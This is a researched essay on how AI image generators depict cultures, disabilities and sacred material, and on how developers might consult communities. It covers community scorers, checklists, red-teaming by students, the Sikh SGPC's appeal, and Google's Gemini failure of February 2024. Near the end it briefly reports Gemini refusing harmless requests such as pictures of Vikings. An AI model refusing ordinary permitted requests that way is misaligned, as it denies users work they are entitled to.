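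Nobody should expect a scorer to reach 1, because people do not fully agree even with themselves. The lead from the blind organisation rated some of the pictures again six months later, and the two sets of ratings agreed at 0.54 on another scale, where 0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement and large disagreements count more than small ones. The scorer's agreement with the lead was much lower, at 0.24. The lead's standard had also become stricter with practice, and several ratings went down because the lead had noticed something new, such as a blindfold or a cane that made no sense in the scene.

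### What the scorer would remove

The researchers also tried the scorers as an output filter, keeping only pictures that scored at least a 4. The untrained model let through 95–100% of the poor pictures (those the lead had rated 1 or 2), while the Community Scorers let through 20–50% of them and kept 69–90% of the good ones (those the lead had rated 4 or 5).

Suppose a system generates 100 pictures, and the lead would call 60 good and 40 poor (an invented split, to keep the arithmetic simple). The untrained filter lets through at least 38 of the 40 poor pictures. A Community Scorer lets through 8 to 20 of them, and 41 to 54 of the 60 good ones. At the better end of both ranges, about one in eight pictures that reach the user is poor. At the worse end, it is about one in three, which isn't much better than the original 40 in 100.

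If the image model were better and only 10 of the 100 pictures were poor, the scorer would catch between 5 and 8 of them but also reject between 9 and 28 good ones. A developer can generate another picture whenever the scorer rejects one, so the delay may be only a few seconds. But the good pictures rejected would all be of disabled people, and some of the users kept waiting would be disabled themselves.

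The test also left out most of the worst pictures. Before the leads saw anything, disability experts removed sexual or violent images, malformed bodies, pictures that didn't show the disability, and insulting details such as pointed ears on a person with dwarfism. They tried up to ten times to get an acceptable picture from each prompt. This spared the leads an unpleasant job, but it means nobody knows how the scorers would rate such pictures. A company would still need its general safety rules for them.

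The plain prompts deliberately covered subjects already in the libraries, so the researchers did not test how well a scorer would judge subjects outside them. The three disability organisations were also unusually easy communities to work with because they had offices, members and contracts. They wanted more pictures of themselves in the world, whereas a people that wants fewer pictures of a ceremony would have little use for a library of 400 photographs of it.

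### Checklists written with community members

A checklist, or rubric, is easier to inspect than a trained scorer, because anyone can read it and see why a picture failed. For *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, researchers held hour-long online workshops with 27 people: ten blind or partially sighted people in the UK, nine people from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala. The UK group discussed the guide cane and the braille notetaker, an electronic device for writing and reading braille. The Tamil group discussed a board game called Pallanguzhi and a drum called the mridangam, and the Kerala group discussed the white and gold Kasavu saree and the Chundan Vallam, a long racing boat.

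Participants looked at generated pictures and real photographs, or heard descriptions of them, and said which ones were fit to show the public and why. The researchers turned these reasons into yes-or-no criteria, and a picture passed only if it met all of them.

They also had GPT-4o write checklists for the same six objects. The one for the Kasavu saree was close to the community's, except that it allowed silk as well as cotton. The one for the braille notetaker required a screen for visual feedback, which is no use to a blind person. The guide cane checklist included a red band, but the researchers learned in the workshops that red on a cane often means the user is deaf as well as blind. The racing boat checklist included decorations such as colourful flags, while the Kerala group wanted a plain wooden bow. The mridangam checklist left out the black disc on the drumhead that gives the drum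 its tone.

Most of these are errors of fact, and a newer model would probably make fewer of them, since GPT-4o dates from 2024. Other differences were matters of preference, which more knowledge would not settle. Braille notetakers, for example, commonly come with either a braille keyboard or an ordinary one. The final checklist accepts both, although the blind participants consistently preferred pictures with a braille keyboard because it shows the tactile side of their culture and supports their campaign for public spending on accessible technology.

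When the researchers applied the checklists by hand to 300 new pictures from five image models, 40% of the guide canes passed. For each of the other objects, 18% or less passed, and none of the 50 racing boats did. OpenAI's GPT-Image-1, the newest of the five models, did much better than the others. Nine of its ten canes passed, but none of its boats did.

### Where automated judging failed

People cannot apply a checklist by hand to millions of pictures, so the researchers gave the same checklists and pictures to GPT-4o. Its verdicts matched the human ones for 78–88% of the pictures, depending on the object. But people had rejected most of the pictures, so rejecting every picture would also have produced high agreement. For the notetakers, it would have matched 92% of the human verdicts, compared with GPT-4o's 82%. It would also have beaten GPT-4o on the drum, the board game and the boat,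 and tied with it on the saree. GPT-4o was clearly better only for the guide cane.

GPT-4o judged some criteria much better than others. It almost always recognised that a cane was white. It agreed with the human judge only 39% of the time on whether the braille in a picture was valid, meaning that the dots stood in proper cells two columns wide. The human found valid braille in 10% of the pictures, and GPT-4o found it in 66%. It also did badly on the shape of the boat's stern and on the drumhead's material, which is hard for anyone to tell from a picture. It accepted only about a fifth of the Pallanguzhi boards that the human accepted. Participants had said that several of the criteria it judged worst were important.

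People who had not been in the workshops also had trouble applying the checklists. A second researcher, who had not met the participants, applied each one, and the two researchers agreed on only 64% of the guide cane pictures. Under one criterion, a Kasavu saree must not have heavy embellishments. The researcher who ran the workshop knew that participants were happy with a decorated border but objected to extra decoration on the body of the saree. The second researcher thought the rule forbade any embellishment. The checklist left out part of the community's standard that the workshop researcher knew, and a software company that bought the checklist would not get that part.

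The participants disagreed on a third of the workshop pictures, and on about 63% of those showing the board game. The researchers left disputed criteria out of the checklists, which kept them short but may favour the majority's view. The finished checklists matched the participants' majority verdicts on over 80% of the pictures, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers had drawn the criteria from those same pictures.

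A checklist and an overall rating can also give opposite results. The lead of the Kenyan organisation would accept an imperfect braille machine if the scene around it was right. A notetaker fails the British checklist if one column of dots is misplaced. The two groups were judging different devices, and they may want different things. But part of the difference comes from the method, because how researchers ask a community for its standards partly shapes the answer. The British participants saw objects on plain backgrounds, so they had no classroom to weigh against the dots.

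### Harms that had no category

Scorers and checklists deal with pictures of things that a community has already named. In *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) instead let people search for whatever they thought was wrong. They worked with universities in Cape Coast in Ghana, Kano in Nigeria, and Mangalore and Phagwara in the Indian states of Karnataka and Punjab. They avoided capitals and the largest cities to reach people whom AI companies seldom ask.

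The students were red-teaming, which means trying to make a system fail so its developers learn about the failure. A student typed a prompt, looked at 12 pictures from several image models, and submitted any that seemed harmful. Lecturers at the universities checked the submissions. Over 12 weeks at each university, the researchers collected 26,139 pairs of prompts and pictures from more than 500 students.

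The form offered four categories of harm: sexually explicit images; violent or graphic images; stereotypes and bias; and hate symbols, hate groups and harassment. These resemble the categories in the companies' rules. Students could also choose "other" and explain in their own words. The researchers used a Google model to sort these explanations into groups, then two researchers read the groups and worked out the themes by hand. They left Nigeria out of this analysis because its students wrote almost no explanations.

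One theme was erasure, in which the model left out what made the subject distinctive. A request for an Ewe surgeon (the Ewe are a people of Ghana and Togo) produced a white man operating on a sheep. The Hindu goddess Saraswati held a guitar instead of her veena, a traditional stringed instrument. A prompt for Diwali produced pictures of Holi, a different festival. None of these pictures is hateful or violent, and the one of the surgeon would be hard to call a stereotype.

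The researchers call another theme normative dissonance, a mismatch between the harm categories in safety guidelines and what a local community considers wrong. Students flagged pictures of Muslims gambling in Mecca, a Sikh man smoking in front of the Golden Temple at Amritsar, and people walking into a temple in sandals. Others flagged pictures of people worshipping at or near another faith's holy place, such as a Christian praying to Jesus in Mecca or a choir singing Christmas carols outside a mosque in Hyderabad.

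Some of the norms were legal or customary. Indian students objected to pictures of people keeping peacocks as pets, which wildlife law forbids, and of the national flag used as a blanket. Others concerned bad luck: a broken mirror, a monitor lizard in the house, or a man cutting his nails on a Thursday. In Ghana, students objected to pictures of Ga fishermen at sea on a Tuesday, when custom forbids fishing.

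These examples share a label, but in some of them the model introduced the offence, while in another the user asked for the offending content. A student in Karnataka asked for Indian children greeting their elders with respect and got a child shaking hands with an old person, when the student expected the child to touch the elder's feet. Another in Ghana asked for an African man waving and got one waving with his left hand, which people there frown upon. A model that followed these customs would have served both students better, and it's hard to see who would object. But the student who got gamblers in Mecca had asked for them. A developer could avoid that picture only by refusing the request, and a film-maker might have a good reason to want it.

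The picture of carol singers is even harder to judge. It insults nobody, and some Muslims and Christians in Hyderabad might like it as a picture of good neighbours. Rastogi and colleagues use "normative dissonance" as a descriptive term and leave open what a developer should do about it. A flag in their data therefore shows that someone thought a picture was wrong, but doesn't establish that a company should block it.

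It also does not show how many others would agree. The national panels that Kiden and colleagues consulted often split over the same picture, and most flags here reflect one student's judgement and a lecturer's approval. University students are also younger, better educated and probably more exposed to Western media than their neighbours. An older person in Phagwara might have flagged different pictures, or more of them.

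The numbers can't measure how often image models offend, because students submitted only failures and had a target of about 5,000 prompts per university. The researchers also influenced what students looked for. They sent back monthly examples of the prompts they wanted more of and discouraged broad ones such as "Indian man". The image models were already old and included 2022 versions of Stable Diffusion. Current models would probably draw Saraswati's instrument correctly, but they might not depict the gamblers any differently, since that picture matched its prompt.

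The researchers compared their collection with an earlier one from an open online contest, in which more than half the participants were probably North American. They expected local students to bring in more local culture, but about 58% of the students' prompts mentioned something specific to a culture, against 74% in the contest, which depended a good deal on one very active participant. The contest's references leaned heavily towards art, while the students' more often covered food, ritual, places, law and relations between people. That breadth matters more for finding gaps in a list of harms than the number of cultural references does.

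### How a picture looks and who may make it

All three projects treat the community's verdict as the right answer and measure how closely general tools match it. The general tools did poorly, for reasons that better technology will only partly remove. A stronger model can learn what a notetaker looks like and when the Ga don't fish. But even if it learned every custom in Punjab, somebody would still have to decide which customs should count and which of two accurate pictures to prefer. A developer that wants to know what a community thinks of its pictures therefore has good reason to ask, and even a few hundred ratings seem to help.

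None of the teams tested whether the community's verdict is better for anyone else. They did not show the approved pictures to sighted Kenyans to see whether they thought more highly of blind students afterwards. Apart from the earlier consultation, they also did not check whether other members of the three organisations would have given the same ratings as their leads.

The findings about automated judging are discouraging for the video of the Aboriginal elder. Language groups' body markings differ largely in the arrangement of their lines and dots, and GPT-4o was worst at judging arrangement. A scorer trained on a group's own ratings might do better. But like a filter for secret stories, it would need the material the group wants to withhold, along with a few hundred generated imitations.

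Another limitation of the formula is that *φ*(*x*, *p*) depends only on the picture and the prompt. It gives the same score whether the person asking is a storyteller with the right to tell the story, a child who may not yet see the ceremony, or a stranger making a joke. A scorer would need a third input, who is asking, to apply a protocol that depends on it.

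## Who may speak for a community, and how could a developer consult it?

In Microsoft's project, each disability organisation could appoint one person to rate pictures for its community. A developer that wants to know what Dalits think of its pictures, or whose approval it needs to depict a painted elder, must first work out who is entitled to answer.

### Speaking for other people

At a feminist book fair in Montreal in 1988, a group of Native Canadian writers asked Anne Cameron, a white Canadian author, to "move over". They told her that her first-person accounts of Native women's lives were disempowering for Native authors, and she agreed.

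In *The Problem of Speaking for Others* (1991), the philosopher Linda Martín Alcoff starts from episodes like this one and asks whether it is ever valid to speak for people less privileged than oneself. She gives two reasons for doubt. A speaker's social position affects what their words mean and how listeners take them, and privileged people who have spoken for others have often strengthened the oppression they meant to oppose.

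Alcoff rejects the rule that everyone should speak only for themselves. Under that rule, people who can't get a hearing would have no allies to speak for them. The rule also wouldn't work, because a woman who describes only her own life still affects what listeners believe about people like her. Alcoff asks would-be speakers to examine why they want to speak, how their position shapes what they say, whom they answer to, and what effect their words will have.

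A developer that writes rules for depicting Aboriginal people is speaking for them in this sense, and so is an Aboriginal employee whose colleagues ask her what Aboriginal people think. Alcoff's point about accountability is probably the most useful here. The community can vote out a council that gives bad advice, but the employee answers to her manager.

Someone treated as a community's spokesperson may not want the role. Townsend and Lupin point out that a person can become a group's legitimate spokesperson just by taking on the role, if nobody objects. But outsiders sometimes treat someone as a spokesperson even when neither she nor the group sees her as one, and they may continue after she protests. A company could easily do this to its own staff or to an artist with a large following.

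### Disagreement and power within a group

Even a spokesperson whom the group accepts may speak mainly for its stronger members. In *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, the central essay of a 1999 book, Okin describes "a real tension" between promoting women's equality and preserving disadvantaged cultures. Many cultural rules concern marriage, sex and children, so they bear most heavily on women, while the people who negotiate for the group are often older men. According to a Times Higher Education review, Okin argues that the state strengthens this elite when it grants rights to the group. Political theorists call the people who lose out "minorities within minorities".

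Okin wanted women, especially younger women, to take part in negotiations about group rights, because she thought older women had often come to uphold the rules. Bhabha, in *Liberalism's Sacred Cow*, replied that her proposal "smacks just a little" of "divide and rule". He also denied that liberal values are foreign to post-colonial peoples or belong only to their young.

An AI company that picked out the members it considered free-thinking would be choosing a community's representatives on its behalf, as colonial governments often did. But a company that spoke only to the chairman of the community's representative body might never hear that women object to how he wants them portrayed. The company could ask the body how it had consulted its members and give dissenters a confidential way to write in, without replacing its leaders. A community's own law sometimes divides authority between groups.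 Where a ceremony belongs to women, for example, a committee of men has no authority to approve a picture of it.

The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò worries about elite capture, in which a group's better-placed members take control of things meant for everyone. His *Being-in-the-Room Privilege* begins with a white journalist who offered him her notes for a story she had abandoned, because she had "no idea what it's like to be Black". He thinks such deference gives authority to whoever from the group is already in the room. The people most affected by injustice are disproportionately likely to be in prison, underemployed or without internet access, according to Cooper Union's *Being in the Room Privilege* (2022), an announcement of a talk he gave.

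None of those people will see an online survey. Táíwò does not conclude that privileged people should stop listening. Jacobin's *Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò* (2022) reports that he thinks deference betrays a sensible older idea, that disadvantage can teach people things others miss. A developer acting on that idea would need to pay for interpreters, travel and meetings outside the capital.

### Elders, councils, artists and relatives abroad

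The people a company is most likely to approach have different kinds of authority.

Elders may hold authority over particular things, so age alone does not determine who can speak on a given matter. An elder may be the right person to ask about a story from her own Country but have no standing to speak about a neighbouring clan's body paint.

Elected councils can sign contracts, and voters can remove their members. They are well suited to general matters, such as whether a company may use a nation's name in advertising. But colonial governments designed some of these councils, and a council may have no authority over ceremonies under its own people's law.

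An artist can often spot a wrong design faster than anyone else. Artists also sell pictures, so they have a legitimate commercial interest in how many pictures an AI model makes, but this may differ from the interests of members who don't paint. An artist who owns the copyright in a clan design may still owe a duty to the clan, as the Australian court found in Johnny Bulun Bulun's case, so the artist's consent alone may not be enough.

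Members of a diaspora are easy for a technology company to reach, and many speak English. For a persecuted people such as the Rohingya, they may be the only members who can speak safely. But they may feel differently about a picture than people at home, as the Irish evaluators of Gemini's images did.

Consultation is harder when a community's membership is disputed. The Cherokee Freedmen descend from people whom Cherokees enslaved. In 2007 Cherokee voters removed most of them from citizenship, and the Cherokee Nation restored their rights only after a federal ruling in 2017. A developer that consulted the nation's government between those years would have heard from an elected body that excluded some of the people with a stake in how AI depicts Cherokee history. A company should not decide who is Cherokee, but it can still listen to the Freedmen, because people have an interest in how they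 are depicted whether or not a council counts them as members.

### What a rater's answer is for

Once a developer has found people to ask, it must decide how to use their answers. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) examines this problem for reinforcement learning with human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's judgments of a model's outputs to train it to produce the kind they prefer. Coyne finds that developers seldom say why those judgments should count, and distinguishes three possible reasons.

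The first is extension, in which raters apply the developer's own judgment to cases it has no time to decide. The company may overrule a rater who disagrees with it. OpenAI's researchers worked this way in 2022 on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and one of their selection tests counted against applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

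Under the evidence model, raters tell the developer something it doesn't know, which may be a fact, such as whether a drum has the right number of strings, or what a community believes or prefers. The developer would be irrational to ignore good evidence, but it still makes the decision.

Under the authority model, the raters' answer counts because of who they are. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature", whose decisions give the developer a reason to act even if it thinks those decisions are mistaken. The developer must agree to be bound by the raters' decisions, and the raters must be independent of the developer.

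The wording of a question can favour one model over another. A company might show the same picture of a painted elder and ask any of these:

- Does this picture comply with our policy? (extension)
- Would people in your community find this picture offensive? (evidence)
- Should our system be able to make this picture? (authority)

The result depends on whether the answers are treated as evidence of opinion or as decisions. Suppose ten members of a language group see the picture, and nine have no objection. The tenth is the custodian of the design and says no. As evidence of opinion, the result is 90% approval, and Coyne would have the developer keep that percentage instead of rounding it up to "yes". If the decision belongs to the custodian, the picture is forbidden. A company that discarded her answer as an outlier would be treating a decision as a measurement error, a kind of mismatch Coyne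 calls self-defeat.

Coyne's account of authority doesn't quite fit the custodian. He thinks raters get authority partly from being a random or representative sample of the population, but she wasn't chosen as part of such a sample, and her authority comes from her people's law. Coyne also mentions other sources of authority, including consent and democratic representation, so his model can probably accommodate her, although his advice to select raters at random cannot.

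His main recommendation, to split a judgment into parts and use a different process for each, applies well here. For the elder, a developer could ask people who know the designs whether the markings are real, a broad range of community members whether the portrayal is demeaning, and the custodian whether anyone may show it.

### Five ways of asking

AI companies' best-known consultations have asked the general public. In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project ran an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI, in which about 1,000 Americans voted on proposed principles for a chatbot and added their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers turned the statements with broad support into a "constitution", and Anthropic trained an experimental model on it. Coyne thinks the method probably mixes authority with evidence, because an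 outside body chooses the principles and an AI model then interprets them.

One principle from the exercise favoured answers that are accessible to people with disabilities and show understanding of them. Anthropic later added a principle on disability rights to the constitution of Claude 3, a model it released in 2024, and credited this research. So a public exercise can produce a rule that helps a particular group, at least when the group is large and most people already support the rule.

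A random national survey is very unlikely to represent a small people. The Navajo Nation has about 400,000 enrolled members in a country of roughly 335 million, so a random sample of 1,000 Americans would include 1.2 of them on average. For a nation of 3,000, only about one such survey in 110 would include any members. Even then, a rule about that nation's masks would need the votes of hundreds of people who had never seen one.

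OpenAI's exercise, which it calls collective alignment, was closer to a consultation. The company reported in 2025 that it had asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank answers to contentious prompts. It treated their rankings as evidence of public preferences, compared them with its Model Spec, and chose which differences to act on.

Researchers at Google DeepMind had tried something more intensive in STELA, a 2024 study that dealt only with text. They held long discussions with small groups from four underrepresented communities in the United States, including African Americans. Participants discussed a chatbot's sample answers, and the researchers turned their comments into rules that participants could review. Discussion brings out people's reasons and sometimes helps them discover what they object to. But the researchers chose the groups, and the company had no obligation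 to adopt the rules, so here too the participants were a source of evidence.

A partnership with a recognised body can go further, because a contract can give the body authority, though how much depends on the terms. The disability organisations that worked with Microsoft chose the photographs in their libraries and could set conditions on their use, but did not get a vote on which image models Microsoft releases.

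Communities can also run their own models. In early 2023, scholars and artists from Ireland, Latin America and the UK began working online with 18 Indigenous people from Argentina, Bolivia, Brazil, Chile and Peru. Rauh, Pitman and De Berduccy (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Indigenous (Self-)Representation*, report that the participants first tried to make pictures of themselves with Midjourney. Most criticized the stereotyped results but were enthusiastic about how much control they had while making them.

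The team then built custom models on top of Stable Diffusion, an image model that anyone can download. Participants can train these models on their own textile patterns, clothing and facial features. The models run offline, so the material doesn't have to pass through a company's servers. This is the clearest case of authority among the five, since the participants decide what the models are trained on and which pictures to exhibit.

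The project also shows how much work self-government takes. Ordinary computers are built for one user with one password, which fits badly with designs that a community looks after together. Internet connections were poor in some places, some participants worked on small and often broken phone screens, and their digital skills varied. Scholars, rather than a community, started the project. Stable Diffusion had already been trained on pictures scraped from the web, and the participants' training adjusts the influence of those pictures but doesn't remove it.

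The cost entries below are rough comparisons, since published accounts of these exercises concentrate on methods and results.

| Method | Who answers | What they decide | Cost | Can they refuse a depiction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | About 1,000 Americans | Principles for an experimental chatbot | Low per person | Only by outvoting others |
| OpenAI's collective alignment | More than 1,000 people worldwide | Nothing directly; OpenAI weighs their rankings | Low per person | No |
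| STELA | Small groups from four US communities | Proposed rules for a chatbot | Moderate | No |
| Partnership with a recognised body | Its officers or custodians | Whatever the contract covers | High, and separate for each body | Yes, if the contract allows it |
| Community-run model | The participants | Training material and pictures | Low for large developers, high for participants | Yes, but only in their own model |

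### The Sikh appeal to AI companies

On 31 July 2025 the Shiromani Gurdwara Parbandhak Committee (SGPC), which runs historic Sikh temples in northern India, contacted AI developers without waiting for an invitation. It emailed a long list of AI services, including ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Grok, Gemini and Midjourney (Moudgil, 2025, *SGPC Raises Objection To AI-Generated Misinformation On Sikhism*). Its president, Harjinder Singh Dhami, objected to altered images of the Gurus, the ten founding teachers of Sikhism, and to distorted versions of Gurbani, the sacred verses. He called the distortion of Gurbani sacrilege and asked the companies to correct it at once.

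Devotees in India and abroad had complained to the committee, according to The Tribune's *SGPC writes to AI platforms, raises concern over 'wrong' information on Gurbani*. Dhami also asked India's home minister for a policy. Later reports on the SGPC's work on AI mention no reply from the companies.

A company that wanted to comply would need to know the rule, and a dispute two months earlier shows why that is difficult. Dhruv Rathee, an Indian YouTuber with more than 28 million followers, posted a 25-minute video on Guru Gobind Singh and the warrior Banda Singh Bahadur, with AI-generated animation. Sikh institutions demanded its removal and the strictest possible government action. The Week's *In soup for AI visuals of Sikh gurus Dhruv Rathee takes down* (2025) reported that Rathee took the video down on 19 May, saying that some viewers felt any animated depiction of the Gurus conflicted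 with their beliefs.

The SGPC had changed its position over the years. ThePrint's *YouTuber Dhruv Rathee takes down video after backlash over AI depiction* reports that the SGPC passed a resolution in 2003 against actors playing the Gurus. In 2014 it allowed an animated film about the four sons of Guru Gobind Singh, and in 2016 it let government vans show the film across Punjab. In 2019 a sub-committee extended the ban to animation.

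Sikh scholars disagree about the result. Dharam Singh, who wrote an encyclopedia of Sikhism, told ThePrint that the SGPC had become overly strict, since the film had taught young people about the Gurus' sacrifices. He still supported the ban on actors, because they would go on to play other roles, and thought the SGPC had to respect the growing number of Sikhs who objected. Amarjit Singh, a professor in Amritsar, listed errors in Rathee's video, such as green war flags. He also wanted the SGPC to give film-makers clear guidelines. A committee had discussed such guidelines in 2000 without much result.

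One party leader told reporters that the Sikh code of conduct prohibits visual representations of the Gurus, but painted portraits of them hang in many Sikh homes. A developer would still have to ask the SGPC whether it wants the developer to refuse requests for still pictures in the style of those portraits.

A developer would also have to ask how far the SGPC's authority extends. Moudgil describes it as representing Sikhs across the world, but its voters live in northern India. They last elected its general house in 2011, and a new election was still overdue in 2025. A 2016 law took the vote from Sehajdharis, Sikhs who have not adopted all the outward forms of the faith. Delhi's Sikh temples have a separate elected committee. On the other hand, that committee and the Akal Takht, the highest Sikh seat of temporal authority, joined the SGPC in condemning Rathee's video, and few communities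 could give a developer a clearer institutional answer.

The SGPC has since tried to build expertise. The Pioneer's *SGPC sets up panel to shield Sikhi from AI* reports that the SGPC approved an AI sub-committee on 13 October 2025 to draft guidelines. NewsDrum's *As India prepares for AI summit, Sikhs take lead* credits lobbying by Harmeet Shah Singh, a journalist who works for the charity UNITED SIKHS in Britain and had found that a Sikh-branded chatbot had produced made-up scripture. Both accounts could be true if the SGPC approved the panel in October and chose its members later.

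The panel first met in February 2026. NewsDrum names nine participants, mostly academics and technical staff, including two from Britain and one from the United States. All nine are named Singh, the name Sikh men traditionally take, and none is named Kaur, the traditional name for women. Okin would probably have noticed the apparent absence of women, and Táíwò the number of academics and technical staff. But a member of the diaspora found the fake verses and brought them to Amritsar.

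In The Tribune's *Task before Sikh Panth*, Harmeet Shah Singh argues for direct talks with companies such as OpenAI, Meta and Google, and writes that "protest rhetoric won't suffice". He wants Sikh institutions to prepare authenticated scripture in a form that companies can use for training. That is a sensible remedy for invented verses, and a developer would need to take more material from the SGPC to carry it out. It would not address pictures of the Gurus, because the objection is to making them at all, however accurate, so a developer would need to generate fewer of them.

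The SGPC has also threatened users of the tools, saying it would take strict legal action against anyone who makes or shares videos that disrespect Sikh history or symbols, according to The Tribune's *SGPC digital task force to check AI content*. A company can reasonably agree not to generate images of the Gurus without helping to prosecute a YouTuber. Fake scripture has also remained a problem. In November 2026 the head of the Akal Takht, Giani Kuldeep Singh Gargajj, called fabricated verses a serious challenge, according to the Punjabi-language newspaper Jagbani.

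### Consent, step by step

Free, prior and informed consent is a fuller procedure than an exchange of emails. Suppose a developer is preparing a video model and wants to know which parts of one Aboriginal language group's ceremonies the model may show.

A developer would begin by asking the group's organisations who holds authority over what. One family may have authority over a story, another over a body design, and a council over everything else. The developer should then announce whom it plans to deal with, through channels the community uses, and allow time for objections. This guards against the false spokespersons that Townsend and Lupin describe.

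The community's body will probably also need money for advice, because few small organisations employ anyone who can assess an AI contract. The developer could pay into a fund that the body controls, so that it can hire its own lawyer and technical adviser. The amount must not depend on whether the body consents, or the consent would hardly be freely given.

People can't judge a model from a description, so the developer should show them what it produces from prompts like those users write, including its failures. But generating samples of a restricted ceremony may itself be a violation, and some community members may not be allowed to see them. The developer therefore has to ask before making the samples, agree on who will look at them, and delete them afterwards.

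The parties can then agree on what the permission covers. Permission to show a public dance in a school video need not include advertising, and permission to generate a design need not include training on photographs of it. The developer should say plainly which steps it cannot reverse, because it can switch off an output within a day but can't easily remove a photograph's influence from a trained model. If the permission has an end date, perhaps two years away, the developer has to ask again.

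A developer should record a group's refusal as carefully as its consent. Otherwise a new manager may find no agreement on file and make the same request to the same committee, and repeated requests become a form of pressure. The record should state what the group refused and when, but the group doesn't have to give its reasons.

Afterwards the developer owes the group a report on which of the group's rules it adopted, which it rejected and why, and how well the filters have worked. It should also reopen the agreement for each new model, because consent to a model that drew vague white stripes doesn't cover a successor that can reproduce a clan's design line by line.

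Companies release new models so often that this last duty could overwhelm a small organisation. A developer could reduce the burden by running an agreed set of prompts on every new model and sending the group only the results that have changed. Existing restrictions would stay in force until the group replied.

The whole procedure is expensive, but a large AI company could afford it for 250 Australian language groups. If each agreement took one employee three months, that work would take 63 people about a year. Agreements with 5,000 peoples around the world would take 1,250 people a year. A developer could sensibly start with the peoples that users ask about most and those that have already complained.

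### Peoples who are hard to ask

Dalits number some 200 million in India alone and have many parties, charities and religious movements, but no body that can consent for all of them. A developer therefore can't get authority from Dalits as a group, but it can gather evidence from many organisations, publish a draft rule and see who objects. Hardly any Dalit organisation would oppose a rule against adding sewage to pictures of Dalit families, so this process is enough to justify that rule, though it wouldn't justify setting one approved way to depict Dalit life.

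In other cases, more than one body claims to speak for a community. During a dispute over the Coastal GasLink pipeline in Canada, elected First Nations councils along the route signed agreements with the company. Wet'suwet'en hereditary chiefs opposed the pipeline and said that the councils' authority covered only their reserves. When two such bodies disagree about secret material, an AI developer could follow the stricter one for the time being, because a mistaken release, unlike a mistaken restriction, can't be reversed. For ordinary depictions, the same policy would let the most conservative faction decide how everyone may appear, so the developer would do better to allow them and keep talking to both bodies.

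Dozens of groups in the Amazon live in isolation by choice, as do the Sentinelese in the Indian Ocean. Outsiders who approach them can bring fatal diseases, so nobody should try to consult them. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights has treated such peoples' rejection of outsiders as relevant to whether they consent to projects on their land. A developer could also read that rejection as a refusal to be depicted.

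There is an argument for publishing some pictures even of isolated groups. In 2008 Brazilian officials released aerial photographs of one such group to prove that it existed, when loggers threatened its forest. A generated picture cannot prove that a group exists, and realistic fakes would make the next real photograph easier to dismiss.

The most awkward case is a norm that is itself secret, because a clan may be unable to say which pattern is forbidden without revealing it. A custodian could instead look at samples and say only whether each is allowed, but those answers also reveal information. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to distinguish between about a million possibilities (2²⁰), so a user who kept testing a precise filter could gradually work out the forbidden pattern.

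A deliberately broad rule avoids revealing which designs are secret. If the developer refuses to depict any of that people's ceremonial paint, including designs the clan would happily share, a user learns only that some of it is restricted. The rule also blocks some harmless pictures, and the clan should decide whether the secrecy is worth that loss.

### Unpaid work and borrowed approval

All of these methods require work from people who did not create the problem. An elder who spends a week explaining body paint to a software company has a week less for her own community, and the company ends up with a better product. In a 2020 paper, Mona Sloane and colleagues argued that participation in machine learning is often unrecognised labour, and warned against "participation washing". Paying people properly answers part of this criticism, but it doesn't help an organisation with three employees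 that receives the same questions from ten companies. Developers could share the results of one consultation if the community allowed it, which would also reduce the developers' costs.

The other complaint is that consultation helps a company deflect blame. Coyne describes a version of this, adapting the idea of "agency laundering" from earlier philosophers. A company advertises that outsiders shaped its system but keeps most of the control, so when something goes wrong, part of the blame appears to fall on the outsiders. A developer would be doing this if it consulted ten elders, overruled three of them and then announced that its model followed Aboriginal guidance.

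Coyne also sees a case for leaving responsibility with the developer, so that somebody answers for the harm. A company can ask for advice honestly if it says it wants only advice, publishes what it heard and defends its own decision. Communities could then judge whether taking part is worth their time.

An article in the UN Chronicle, a United Nations magazine, argued in September 2026 that Indigenous people should be decision-makers in AI governance instead of "consultees" or "validators". The writers, who were not stating an official UN position, want Indigenous people on the bodies that set standards, audit systems, review risks and decide which kinds of AI are acceptable in Indigenous contexts. They want consent to cover design, deployment, evaluation and revision, and they ask who "has the power to say no".

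A vote on a standards body would correct a weakness of the public exercises and STELA, in which participants commented on a system after other people had chosen its purpose and categories. Someone with a vote could propose a category for restricted ceremonies before anyone trained the model.

But a seat on a board raises the problem of authority again. The article puts the world's Indigenous population at more than 476 million, in thousands of communities, and no board could include a member from each. A Sámi member could help decide that every developer must seek consent before generating restricted designs, but she would have no more right than OpenAI to give that consent for a clan in Arnhem Land.

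## Should general rules or community protocols decide?

General safety rules should decide cases where almost anyone can recognise the harm, such as a picture that mocks people for their race. They also protect peoples whom no company has consulted. Community protocols should govern material whose rules only the community knows, such as a clan's body paint. Hard cases arise when the two conflict or when a developer has no protocol to follow.

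### Gemini in February 2024

The best-known failure of a general rule about depicting people occurred in Google's Gemini app. Google launched the app's image feature in early February 2024 and stopped it from showing people about three weeks later. In Raghavan (2024), *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, a Google senior vice president explained that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because its users live all over the world and someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity. But the tuning did not allow for prompts where a range was plainly wrong.

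The Verge's *Google apologizes for "missing the mark" after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis* (2024) reports that users who asked for Nazi-era German soldiers got people of colour in uniform. A request for "a US senator from the 1800s" produced what appeared to be Black and Native American women. The first woman in the Senate, who was white, served in 1922, and Congress did not make all Native Americans born in the country citizens until 1924. Showing a Native American woman as a senator hides the fact that the Senate of that century was passing laws to take her people's land, even though the picture may look generous.

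Google was responding to a real problem. The Verge cites an earlier Washington Post test in which an image generator drew "a productive person" as white and almost always male, and "a person at social services" as a person of colour. Google's mistake was to apply one correction to nearly every prompt. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. One reporter could not get a picture of Vikings, though a colleague could.

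The case counts against crude general rules more than against general rules as such. The developer could have found out who sat in the Senate in 1850 without a community protocol, and a better general rule would have been to follow the historical record when a prompt names a period. That rule works only for facts that the developer knows or can look up. Perhaps a few hundred people could see that an elder's markings were wrong, compared with the millions who could see that the soldiers were.

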